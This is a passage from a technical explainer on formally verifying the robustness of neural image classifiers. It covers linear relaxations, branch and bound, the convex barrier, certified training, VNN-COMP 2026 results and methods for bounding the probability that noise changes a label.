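The lower line matters for units that enter with a positive weight. Any line through zero with a slope from 0 to 1 is valid. CROWN uses slope 1 if u is larger than |l| and slope 0 otherwise, while Fast-Lin and DeepZ make the lower line parallel to the upper one. To find the highest margin in the square, one subtracts a lower bound on h₂ from h₁. Slope 1 gives the exact answer of 1.8, the parallel line gives 1.89, and slope 0 gives 2.3. A later method, α-CROWN, tunes the slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping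 early only makes the result looser.

Before it can draw these lines, the method needs l and u for every hidden unit. It finds them layer by layer from the first, treating each unit in turn as the output and substituting backwards from it. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a practical network can have millions of units, each needing its own calculation. Errors also build up, because loose ranges in early layers produce looser lines in later ones.

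### Branch and bound

An unstable unit stops being a problem once its sign is known. Branch and bound uses this to turn a linear relaxation into a complete method:

1. Run an attack. If it finds an image with another label, stop.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin. If it is above zero, the image is certified.
3. Otherwise, pick an unstable unit and split the problem in two, with the unit on in one part and off in the other.
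4. Bound each part, drop the parts whose bound is above zero, and split the rest again.

For the two-pixel image, one split on the sign of x₁ − x₂ is enough to find the exact minimum margin. Where this difference is positive, h₂ equals x₁ − x₂ and the margin is 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. Where it is negative, h₂ is zero and the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.7. The minimum is the smaller of the two bounds, 0.2.

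The bound of 0.7 does not use the condition that defines its part, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. β-CROWN accounts for such a condition by adding a nonnegative multiple β of the nonpositive quantity to the margin. Within the part, this can only lower the value, so the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1 the function becomes (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, whose minimum over the square is 1.2. This is the true minimum for the part, which the network reaches at (0.6, 0.6). As with the slopes, an algorithm can tune β by gradient ascent.

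The table compares the methods on this image. The last column gives the size of the largest square that each one certifies:

| Method | Lower bound on the margin at ε = 0.4 | Certified up to ε = |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.6 | 0.25 |
| Lipschitz constant | −0.13 | 0.35 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| One split | 0.2 | 0.5 |

At ε = 0.45, the linear bound is −0.1 and the true minimum is 0.1, so the label can be certified only with the split.

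In a ReLU network the splitting must end, because the network is linear once every unit's sign is known. But 30 unstable units can produce about a billion parts, so the order of the splits and the quality of the bound in each part both matter. Graphics processors help because they can bound thousands of parts at once. Some tools also add cutting planes, extra inequalities that hold for the real network but not for all of the relaxed one. For networks with only a few inputs, splitting the input ranges often works better than splitting on units.

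The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these techniques and has won VNN-COMP, the annual competition for such tools, for the last two years. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the verifier's developers describe a further addition that cuts away portions of a part that are already known to be safe. It reduced the total running time on one group of control problems by more than half.

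### Why the worst case is exponential

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. One run of the network can confirm that a given image gets a different label, but finding such an image is as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. No known algorithm solves all of those problems in less than exponential time. Proving that no such image exists is at least as hard as finding one.

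One can see why by writing a logic puzzle as a network. In the 3-SAT problem, variables are true or false, and the aim is to satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1. This clause fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, and for inputs of 0 or 1 the unit ReLU(b − a − c) is positive in exactly that case. One such unit per clause makes

y₁ = 1 − (the sum of the clause units),

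which reaches 1 only if every clause holds. To rule out in-between inputs, a second output y₂ adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over the variables. Each term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive everywhere between. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, and a fast, exact verifier for all networks would be a fast solver for all such puzzles.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test problems built in this way, with 2 to 100 variables and known answers. Four tools solved all of them. The theorem describes the worst case, and many networks are much easier.

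Verification has become much faster on an older set of problems, the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. In early work, checking a property of one of these networks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs did not finish. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 properties with a limit of 116 seconds each. However, these networks have 300 units and take only five numbers as input, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

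### The convex barrier

Without splitting, better lines tighten the bounds only up to a limit. Salman and colleagues proved that this limit applies to all methods that relax each activation function separately, as a function of its own input z, including CROWN, Fast-Lin and DeepZ. None of them can give tighter bounds than using the full triangle for every unit and solving the resulting linear programme exactly. The same limit applies to methods that use the dual problem, which optimise multipliers instead of unit values.

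The bound in the two-pixel example already reaches this barrier. At (0.6, 0.1) the true value of h₂ is 0.5, but the triangle allows values up to 0.65. The margin can then be as low as 0.7 − 0.65 = 0.05, the bound CROWN found. No other relaxation of h₂ as a function of x₁ − x₂ alone can raise this bound.

To see whether the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues spent more than 22 years of processor time solving the full linear programmes. For each test set they bounded the share of images that the network gets wrong or that some allowed change makes it get wrong. An attack gives a lower bound on this share, and verification gives an upper bound. These are results for a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units:

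| Training | ε | Wrong on clean images | Attack | Exact solver, one-hour limit | Full triangle | Fast linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.1% | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 3.3% | 15.9% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| On linear bounds | 0.1 | 4.1% | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

The full triangle improved on the fast bound by about ten points for the first two networks, but the remaining gap to the attack was more than four times that improvement. The exact solver often ran out of time on these networks, so the true share lies between the solver's figure and the attack's. In a second test on ten images per dataset, the certified distance for most MNIST networks was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distance at which the attack succeeded.

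The barrier depends on treating the ReLU as a function of one number. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, still relax one unit at a time but treat its output as a function of all the values that feed into it. In the two-pixel example those are x₁ and x₂, and on the square the inequality

h₂ ≤ (x₁ − 0.6) + 0.625(0.9 − x₂)

always holds. Since h₂ is convex, checking the four corners is enough. Subtracting this bound from x₁ + x₂ gives a margin of at least 1.625x₂ + 0.0375, whose minimum is exactly 0.2. The tighter relaxation thus does without a split what the triangle cannot do at all. The drawback is the number of such inequalities, which can grow exponentially with the number of values feeding into the unit, so a practical method has to search for the few that help. In deeper layers it also treats the incoming values as a box, which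 again ignores how they depend on one another.

### Relaxing several units together

A natural next step is to relax groups of units jointly. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved that this does not give exact bounds, even with unlimited computing power and a relaxation that uses the smallest possible convex set for each entire layer.

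Their counterexample has two inputs, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5), u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. When both units are on, their sum is at most 1. Either unit can reach 2, but only while the other is off. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are therefore possible and (1, 1) is not, and the smallest output is 1. But any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains the point halfway between them, which is (1, 1). There the output is 0, so no method that passes a convex set from one layer to the next can prove a lower bound above 0.

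Multiplying the output by 100 makes the error 100. Mao and colleagues proved that, for any set of inputs with flat sides, the error can be made arbitrarily large by choosing a suitable network. The result also holds for methods that consider any fixed number of neighbouring layers together, and for networks with sigmoid or tanh activations.

There are two ways to overcome this limit. The first is to split the inputs. In the counterexample, splitting on the sign of u₁'s input raises the best bound from 0 to 0.5. A further split on the sign of u₂'s input leaves only convex sets of reachable points, and the bound becomes exactly 1. The second is to add ReLU units that leave the network's output unchanged but let the relaxation compute tighter bounds. The number of extra units needed grows only polynomially. Adding units does not overcome the limit for the triangle relaxation, which cannot give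 exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers.

These results describe what is possible with unlimited resources and don't measure how often a joint relaxation is too loose on a trained image classifier. Computing a joint relaxation for a whole layer would also be far too slow. Still, the results explain why the strongest tools split problems as well as tighten their relaxations.

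### Training networks that are easier to bound

The looseness of a bound depends on the network's weights as well as the method. For example, another two-pixel network, with h₁ = ReLU(x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(−x₂), gives every image the same label as the original network, apart from ties. At ε = 0.4, its first unit lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and its second is always 0, so plain intervals give the exact minimum margin of 0.1. Training can steer a network towards weights like these.

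The usual approach puts the bounds into the training loss. At each step, the algorithm runs interval propagation on the training image and computes the loss from the lower bound on the correct class's logit and the upper bounds on the others. For the original two-pixel network at ε = 0.4, these bounds are 0.7 for A and 1.3 for B, which give A a probability of only 35%. Gradient descent then changes the weights to raise this worst-case probability, which makes the intervals narrower and more of the units stable.

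Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) achieved some of the best certified accuracies of the time by training with intervals, even though these are the loosest bounds of all. The network adapts to whichever bound it is trained on, so the bound's looseness on an ordinary network matters less. The last row of the table above shows the same adaptation for linear bounds. The exact solver finished within the hour on every image, and even the fast bound came within four points of the exact answer.

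This raises the error on clean images, and the error climbs steeply with ε. For the MNIST network trained on linear bounds, the clean error was 4% at ε = 0.1, 16% at 0.2, 39% at 0.3 and 68% at 0.4. More recent methods preserve more accuracy by combining two losses, one computed on attacked images and one on interval bounds. However, simple bounds are no longer enough to certify the resulting networks, so certification also requires branch and bound.

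Ladner and colleagues report figures for six convolutional networks trained with such a mixture, MTL-IBP. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network:

| Images and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
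| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The ordinary VGG-19 from an earlier section classified 92% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Clean accuracy is about 7 to 9 points lower than that with certification at two brightness steps, and about 35 points lower at eight. LipNeXt's higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, 81.7%, is for an L2 radius of 36/255, whereas the corners of the L∞ box at 2/255 are three times as far from the original image.

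Timeouts make it unclear whether the wide or the standard network is more robust at 2/255. The wide network appears less robust, but if every image that timed out were safe, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. Across all six networks, the 2,994 timeouts alone used about 35 days of computing.

### What current verifiers can settle

VNN-COMP 2026 compared 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. For an image classifier, the property is usually that every image within distance ε of a given image gets the same label. A tool gains points for proving the property or finding a counterexample, and loses many points for a wrong answer.

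α,β-CROWN came first on the main set of benchmarks with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points. Vibecheck followed with 2,279. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. These are α,β-CROWN's results on the benchmarks closest to a perception module:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
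| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Certified training (the six networks above) | – | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The largest network has a perfect score and the smallest ones do not, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Difficulty depends more on how many units the allowed changes can switch. Some of the VGG-16 instances allow changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 values. A single pixel affects only 576 of the 3.2 million units in the first layer, because the layer has 64 filters and each 3 × 3 filter covers the pixel at nine positions. The 18 proofs therefore do not show that verifiers can handle ordinary ImageNet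 classifiers under changes of a useful size to the whole image.

The organisers and proposers of the benchmarks chose the instances to be informative, so none of these percentages is a certified accuracy. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the proposers removed the easiest images, which CROWN could verify without any splitting. They kept some images with known counterexamples, around 18% for CIFAR-100, to catch tools that give false results. The certified-training instances are even harder, because 36 of the 60 come from images that had previously taken α,β-CROWN more than 100 seconds, and half of those 36 had timed out at 1,000 seconds.

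Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN helps to show what branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of them settles the instance. It found all 33 of the CIFAR-100 counterexamples but proved nothing on either set of residual networks, where α,β-CROWN proved 266 instances. Branch and bound probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since α,β-CROWN settled a few of the TinyImageNet instances in under a second. The two programs were nearly equal on a set of malware classifiers, where SuperSimple proved 120 instances and α,β-CROWN proved 121.

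Relaxations do badly on the traffic-sign networks, whose units output only +1 or −1. This saves memory and power in a car, but it means that the bounds on an unstable unit span the full range from −1 to +1, however little its input moves. No tool proved any of the 45 instances, which had ε between 1 and 15 brightness steps. α,β-CROWN found label changes in 36 of them, so at most nine could have been proved.

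Two other benchmarks cover object detection and camera movement. The first uses a small version of the object detector YOLO on 52 × 52 images and requires at least one predicted box to keep reporting the right object. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 instances. The second, MetaRoom, records the lowest and highest value of each pixel as the camera moves. The verifier then checks every image whose pixels stay within these ranges, including many that no camera movement could produce, because each pixel can vary independently. This yielded 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples in 100 instances, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

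### Vision transformers

The competition's two transformers are much smaller than DeiT-S, the transformer in the noise-injection experiments described earlier, which has 12 layers and about 300 times as many parameters. One has two layers and the other three, with three attention heads each. Their developers replaced LayerNorm with batch normalisation to make them easier to verify. The developers trained both models mainly on attacked images, and added an interval loss with a small weight for the three-layer one. The models classify 60% and 62% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

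Attention is difficult to relax because it multiplies quantities that depend on the same pixels. If a number a lies between −1 and 1, its square lies between 0 and 1, but multiplying the intervals as if the two factors were unrelated gives −1 to 1. The softmax also contains exponentials and a division. Fixing the sign of a ReLU's input makes the ReLU linear. Splitting the range of a product or an exponential tightens its relaxation, but no finite number of splits makes it linear.

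At ε = 1/255 with 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 images safe, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. The proposers had removed images that a CROWN-like method could verify easily and those on which a strong attack succeeded. The attack used 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points, so most of the 77 images that α,β-CROWN left unproved are probably safe, but the bounds are too loose to show it.

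Another tool, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200, but this result deserves caution. ACT proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 instances, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, and gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The organisers count a claim as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, and no tool found one. A false proof would be hard to expose this way because the proposers had filtered out nearly all the images with counterexamples, and they warn that this set may not reveal unsound tools.

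Even a correct proof at ε = 1/255 covers little camera noise, because it applies only when every value changes by at most one brightness step. Independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half a step exceeds that limit in 4.6% of draws, so in a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image, about 140 of the 3,072 values would fall outside the range the proof covers.

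## Bounding the probability that noise changes the label

A worst-case proof covers only the noisy copies in its allowed set, but a bound on the probability that the label changes can allow for copies outside that set if they are rare. There are two ways to get such a bound for a fixed network and a stated noise distribution. Sampling runs the network on random noisy copies and counts the label changes. Analytic methods use the network's weights to work out how much of the noise distribution leads to another label.

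### Counting label changes

Suppose the network labels n independent noisy copies of an image, and k of them get a different label from the clean image. The estimated flip probability is k/n. If the true value is p, the standard error of this estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For the two-pixel image at σ = 0.25, p is 2.28%, so an estimate from 1,000 draws has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. The formula for the standard error doesn't include the number of pixels or weights, so a larger network only makes each run slower.

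When p is small, the standard error is about p/√(np), where np is the expected number of flips. A standard error of a tenth of p therefore requires about 100 flips, which takes 4,300 draws for the two-pixel image and 100 million for a flip probability of one in a million.

A standard error describes the typical size of the error but does not limit it. Hoeffding's inequality does: whatever p is, the estimate falls short of it by t or more with a probability of at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this probability to 5% gives the upper bound

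k/n + √(ln 20 / (2n)).

With 23 flips in 1,000 draws, the bound is 2.3% + 3.9% = 6.2%. The added term is the same for every flip probability p, so it must be large enough for p = 1/2, where the estimate varies most, and it is far larger than necessary when flips are rare.

The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the exact binomial distribution of the number of flips. If k flips are observed, the one-sided 95% upper limit is the flip probability p at which k or fewer flips would occur with probability 5%. For 23 flips in 1,000 draws, that limit is 3.2%. A two-sided 95% interval, with 2.5% on each side, runs from 1.5% to 3.4%.

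If none of n noisy copies of an image changes label, the 95% upper confidence limit on the flip probability p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. A thousand copies without a flip therefore put the limit at 0.3%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million copies, whereas Hoeffding's bound would require 1.5 trillion. At 10,000 images a second, three million copies take five minutes, and the three billion needed for a limit of one in a billion take three and a half days. A single flip raises the limit from 3/n to 4.7/n.

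These confidence levels assume that the tester chose n in advance. Drawing noise samples until the bound looks good enough makes a misleading result more likely. Testing many images has a similar effect, since we can expect up to about 50 of 1,000 separate 95% bounds to fail. For 95% confidence that all 1,000 hold, each may have only a 0.005% chance of failing, which raises the bound from 3/n to 9.9/n.

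### Multilevel splitting for rare flips

Multilevel splitting, a method from 1951, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Webb and colleagues adapted a version that chooses the steps automatically. In terms of the margin, it works as follows:

1. Draw N noisy copies of the image and compute their margins.
2. Set a level so that a chosen share of the copies, say a tenth, have margins at or below it. If that level would be below zero, use zero.
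3. Multiply a running estimate, which starts at 1, by the share of copies at or below the level.
4. Discard the other copies and refill the set to N by duplicating survivors at random.
5. Move each copy by several small random steps. Reject any step that takes the margin back above the level, and accept the rest by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which preserves the relative probabilities of the original noise.
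6. Return to step 2, and stop once the level reaches zero.

For the image (0.6, 0.7) at σ = 0.125, about one noisy copy in 90 million changes label, so plain sampling would rarely find one that does, even in ten million draws. If each level keeps a tenth of the copies, splitting reaches zero in eight levels. With 1,000 copies and ten moves per copy between levels, it needs about 71,000 network runs.

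If the moved copies were independent, the relative standard error would be 9.5% for each estimated share and √8 × 9.5%, or 27%, for the product of all eight. Plain sampling would need about 1.3 billion draws for the same precision, nearly 20,000 times as many.

The Clopper–Pearson guarantee does not hold for splitting because the later copies are not independent. When 100 survivors are copied to fill 1,000 places, each produces about ten copies, which may still be close together after a few small moves. More moves reduce the correlation but require more runs.

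The copies can also miss a region. Suppose the margin falls gradually towards one group of label changes but drops suddenly at the edge of another. The early levels tend to keep copies near the gradual slope, and small moves from there may never reach the sudden drop. If they don't, the estimate is too low, and we can't detect the error by examining the surviving copies.

If no noise can change the label, the level never reaches zero and the basic algorithm runs forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop the algorithm and return zero when its running estimate of the flip probability falls below a chosen threshold. The returned zero is a statistical conclusion, since only the estimate is known to be below the threshold. But if the algorithm finds a copy with a negative margin, the flip probability is certainly above zero.

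Webb and colleagues chose splitting over importance sampling, which they note works poorly with many input dimensions. Importance sampling draws more noise from the regions where the label seems likely to change, then uses weights to correct for the bias.

### From linear bounds to a probability

Analytic methods can bound the flip probability without sampling any noisy images. PROVEN (2019) starts from the linear relaxation described earlier, which gives linear functions that lie below and above the margin on a bounded set of images. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, explain how PROVEN turns these functions into probabilities. The margin can be negative only where the lower function is negative, so the probability that the lower function is negative is an upper bound on the probability that the margin is negative. For Gaussian noise, Φ gives the lower function's probability directly.

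A bounded set always leaves out some Gaussian noise. For the two-pixel image at σ = 0.25, a square that extends three standard deviations in each direction contains 99.5% of the noise. On this square, x₁ + x₂ is never negative and x₁ − x₂ runs from −1 to 2. The relaxation gives

margin ≥ (x₁ + 5x₂ − 2) / 3.

With noisy pixels, the right-hand side has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.42, so it is negative with probability 12.0%. Adding the 0.5% probability outside the square gives an upper bound of 12.5% on the probability that the label changes. The upper function is 2x₂, so the label changes wherever x₂ is negative within the square, which gives a lower bound of 2.1%.

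The true value, 2.28%, is close to the lower bound and far from the upper one. A smaller square tightens the linear function but leaves out more noise. At 2.5 standard deviations, the upper bound falls to 9.9%, but shrinking the square much further raises it again.

### Dividing the noisy images into boxes

Dividing the set of images into smaller pieces tightens the bounds. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, divide it into boxes, each of which limits every pixel to a range. Their algorithm, PV, repeats these steps:

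1. Take the undecided boxes with the highest probability.
2. Use a linear relaxation to bound the margin in each.
3. If the lower bound is positive, mark the box safe. If the upper bound is negative, mark it as a label change.
4. Cut every other box in two along one pixel's range.

The total probability of the boxes marked as label changes is a lower bound on the probability that noise changes the label. Adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives an upper bound. Both bounds hold throughout the computation, so a user can stop whenever the gap between them is small enough.

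With independent Gaussian noise, the probability that the noise falls in a box is the product of the probabilities that each coordinate falls within its side of the box. For correlated noise, PV adds a linear layer in front of the network that turns independent noise into correlated noise, and divides the space of independent noise into boxes. Boxes can extend to infinity, so the algorithm can also divide the tails of the distribution.

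On the two-pixel square, four cuts along x₂ are enough for a useful answer:

| Cut at x₂ = | What it settles | Undecided probability | Bounds on the flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Everything above is safe | 49.7% | 0–50.3% |
| 0.125 | Everything above is safe | 6.5% | 0–7.1% |
| −0.0625 | Everything below changes label | 5.4% | 1.1–7.1% |
| 0.03125 | Everything above is safe | 1.8% | 1.1–3.4% |

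The upper bounds include the 0.5% probability outside the square. A few cuts are enough here because the boundary runs parallel to the x₁ axis. A diagonal boundary would need a strip of small boxes along it. Cutting the range of each of d inputs once gives 2ᵈ boxes, which is 32 for five inputs and more than 10⁹⁰⁰ for a CIFAR-10 image.

Boetius and colleagues tested PV on networks with few inputs. One test used the five-input ACAS Xu networks. With inputs drawn evenly from a fixed range, the task was to bound how often a network breaks a rule about its advice to the aircraft. PV ran on a desktop processor without a graphics card. For comparison, the last row gives exact values from a slower method, ProVe_SLR, with its running time:

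| Result | Network 4,3 | Network 4,9 | Network 5,8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| PV after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| PV after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact value | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) |

For the first network, an estimate from a million random inputs would have a standard error of 0.012 percentage points, while PV's interval is still 0.63 points wide after an hour. But PV's interval is certain to contain the true probability, barring rounding errors, which Boetius and colleagues do not account for.

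Boetius and colleagues also tested how PV's running time grows, using networks that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The task was to compare probabilities for men and women. PV handled up to seven input variables in less than 30 minutes, but with eight it exceeded the one-hour limit. With four variables, the size of the network hardly affected the running time, even with 10,000 units in one layer. They suggest that the larger networks may not have had more complicated decision boundaries.

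In theory, PV always determines whether a probability meets a threshold, unless the probability exactly equals the threshold or ties between labels have positive probability. The proof also requires that the algorithm never permanently stop cutting any input's range. The cutting rule used in the experiments does not guarantee this, but a variant that regularly cuts the longest side does, and it performed about as well.

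### Using regression trees to choose the cuts

Cuts that follow the boundary leave fewer undecided boxes than cuts through the middle. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use samples to find such cuts. A probabilistic hull is a box aligned with the noise distribution, so its probability is easy to calculate.

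The method takes the most probable undecided hull, runs the network on sample points inside it and measures how far each output lies from the boundary. If the outputs fall on both sides, it discards most of the points whose outputs are far from the boundary and draws replacements. It then fits a regression tree, which repeatedly splits the hull on one input at a time so that the outputs within each part become more alike. The final parts are smaller hulls, which CROWN classifies as safe, unsafe or undecided. The samples affect only where the cuts go, so the bounds remain true for any draw, though an unlucky one can slow the method down.

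On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, the method left 1.5% to 7.6% of the probability undecided after 47 to 386 seconds of parallel computing. ProbStar, an earlier method that works only with ReLU networks, left 4.6% to 12.0% undecided and took 145 to 747 seconds.

So much probability remains because the experiments stop when every undecided hull has a probability of at most 0.001%, whatever their total probability. For 7.6% to remain, there must be at least 7,600 such hulls. The settings came from a search over 250 combinations on one of the nine networks, the one with the narrowest final interval.

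Li, Chen and colleagues report that ordinary branch and bound did not finish on any of the nine networks within two hours. But their version always halves the longest side, whereas in their experiments Boetius and colleagues chose cuts by estimating how much each would improve the bounds. So the comparison does not show how much faster the trees are than PV with its own rule for choosing cuts.

Dimension remained a problem even with the trees. The method left 8% to 65% of the probability undecided on networks that control a simulated rocket landing, which have nine inputs and five layers of 20 units. ProbStar left 36% to 83% undecided on the same networks.

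### Splitting on the signs of units

For images, splitting the range of one pixel at a time achieves little. BaB-prob, the method of Wang and Tsiotras, instead splits on whether a ReLU unit is on or off, as the strongest worst-case verifiers do. For each part, the method bounds the probability that the part's sign conditions hold and the margin is positive. Adding the bounds for all the parts gives bounds for the whole image.

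On the two-pixel square, a single split on the sign of x₁ − x₂ again makes the margin linear in each part. The margin is 2x₂ in one part and x₁ + x₂ in the other, and x₁ + x₂ cannot be negative on this square. The probability of a label change inside the square is therefore exactly 2.13%. Including noise that falls outside the square, the total probability of a label change is between 2.1% and 2.7%, a narrower range than four cuts into boxes gave.

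In a network with many unstable units, the order in which BaB-prob splits them matters. One version splits units layer by layer, starting from the first layer, so it never has to relax the sign conditions. The other first splits the units expected to improve the margin's bound most, and skips those whose sign conditions are still too loose. This second version needed up to a hundred times fewer splits on convolutional networks, but the layer-by-layer version did better on fully connected ones.

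Wang and Tsiotras tested 30 images per network, with 120 seconds per image on a graphics card. The task was to decide whether the correct class beats one randomly chosen rival in at least 95% of noisy copies. The table gives the share of images that each method settled, using their own implementation of PROVEN:

| Network | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, by layer | BaB-prob, by expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
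| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 units | 70% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 7% | 7% | 57% | 20% |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers, 64 channels | 37% | 0% | 47% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 50% | 43% | 100% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 3% | 0% | 13% | 33% |

PROVEN's average time never exceeded 0.05 seconds, so it is a sensible first step even when it often fails. The ranking of the methods changes for networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, where PV settled 92% of the problems and BaB-prob settled 48%.

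The noise in these image tests was very weak. Wang and Tsiotras chose it so that 99.7% of draws had an L2 length of at most 0.02 for MNIST and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. If the noise has the same standard deviation σ in every pixel and pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is about 0.17 brightness steps for MNIST and 0.04 for CIFAR-10. The low success rates on convolutional networks therefore occurred with noise well below half a brightness step, the earlier upper estimate for processed photographs taken in good light.

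### When the region probabilities come from sampling

Wang and Tsiotras prove that BaB-prob is sound and complete for ReLU networks, but the proof assumes that the probability of each region is known exactly. Sign conditions produce regions with slanted sides, whose Gaussian probability has no simple formula in many dimensions. Boetius and colleagues cited this difficulty as a reason that splitting on units is hard to use for probabilities. Wang and Tsiotras estimated every region's probability in their experiments from 100,000 random draws, so the experimental results hold only with a stated confidence.

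They calculate this confidence from Bernstein's inequality, which resembles Hoeffding's but takes the variance into account. If the estimated lower bound P̂ exceeds the threshold η, the chance that the true lower bound is below η is at most

exp(−N(P̂ − η)² / (2V + ⅔(P̂ − η))).

Here N is the number of draws per region, and V is the sum of p(1 − p) over all regions, where p is each region's lower bound. Because the true values of p are unknown, Wang and Tsiotras use estimates instead. More than 99.5% of the decisions had a calculated confidence above 99.99%.

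Splitting increases V. With η = 95%, an estimate of 95.3% is enough for 99.99% confidence if there is a single region, but the estimate must reach about 96.3% if the same probability is spread over many small regions. The formula also treats the final estimate as a single test, although the algorithm checks after every split whether it can stop.

Running the whole network on 100,000 noisy copies corresponds to the case with one region, so plain sampling would answer the same question with a smaller safety margin, probably in less time, and without access to the weights. BaB-prob gives a stronger guarantee only if the region probabilities come from exact integration or from numerical methods with proven error limits.

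Wang and Tsiotras checked their method on small random networks by sampling. For each network, they estimated the true probability to within 0.1 percentage points with more than 99.99% confidence, which takes about five million draws under Hoeffding's bound. For networks with five inputs, both versions of BaB-prob matched all 30 reference answers, while PROVEN reached a conclusion on only four.

### Comparing sampling with analytic bounds

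| Method | Result | Access needed | Effect of more pixels | Smallest probability it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Bounds with a stated confidence | Labels | Slower runs | About 3/n |
| Multilevel splitting | An estimate | Logits | Slower runs, and often more moves per copy | Far below 1/n, but without a guarantee |
| PROVEN | Certain bounds | Weights | Looser bounds | No fixed limit |
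| Boxes (PV, probabilistic hulls) | Certain bounds | Weights | Up to exponentially more boxes | Limited by the undecided probability |
| BaB-prob as tested | Bounds with a stated confidence | Weights | More units to split | Limited by the region sampling and the noise left out |

Of these methods, only plain sampling works with a commercial classifier that returns just labels. It also doesn't need a formula for the noise, so a tester can use the output of a camera simulator or repeated photographs of a fixed scene. The analytic methods have no comparable results for moderate probabilities on large image networks.

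Bounds based on certification are more practical than sampling when the flip probability is very small. Suppose the noise in the two-pixel image has a standard deviation of only σ = 0.05. Linear relaxation certified this image for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, which is now eight standard deviations. The label can change only if at least one pixel changes by more than that, so the flip probability is at most 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. Establishing the same bound by sampling would take about 10¹⁵ draws without a flip.

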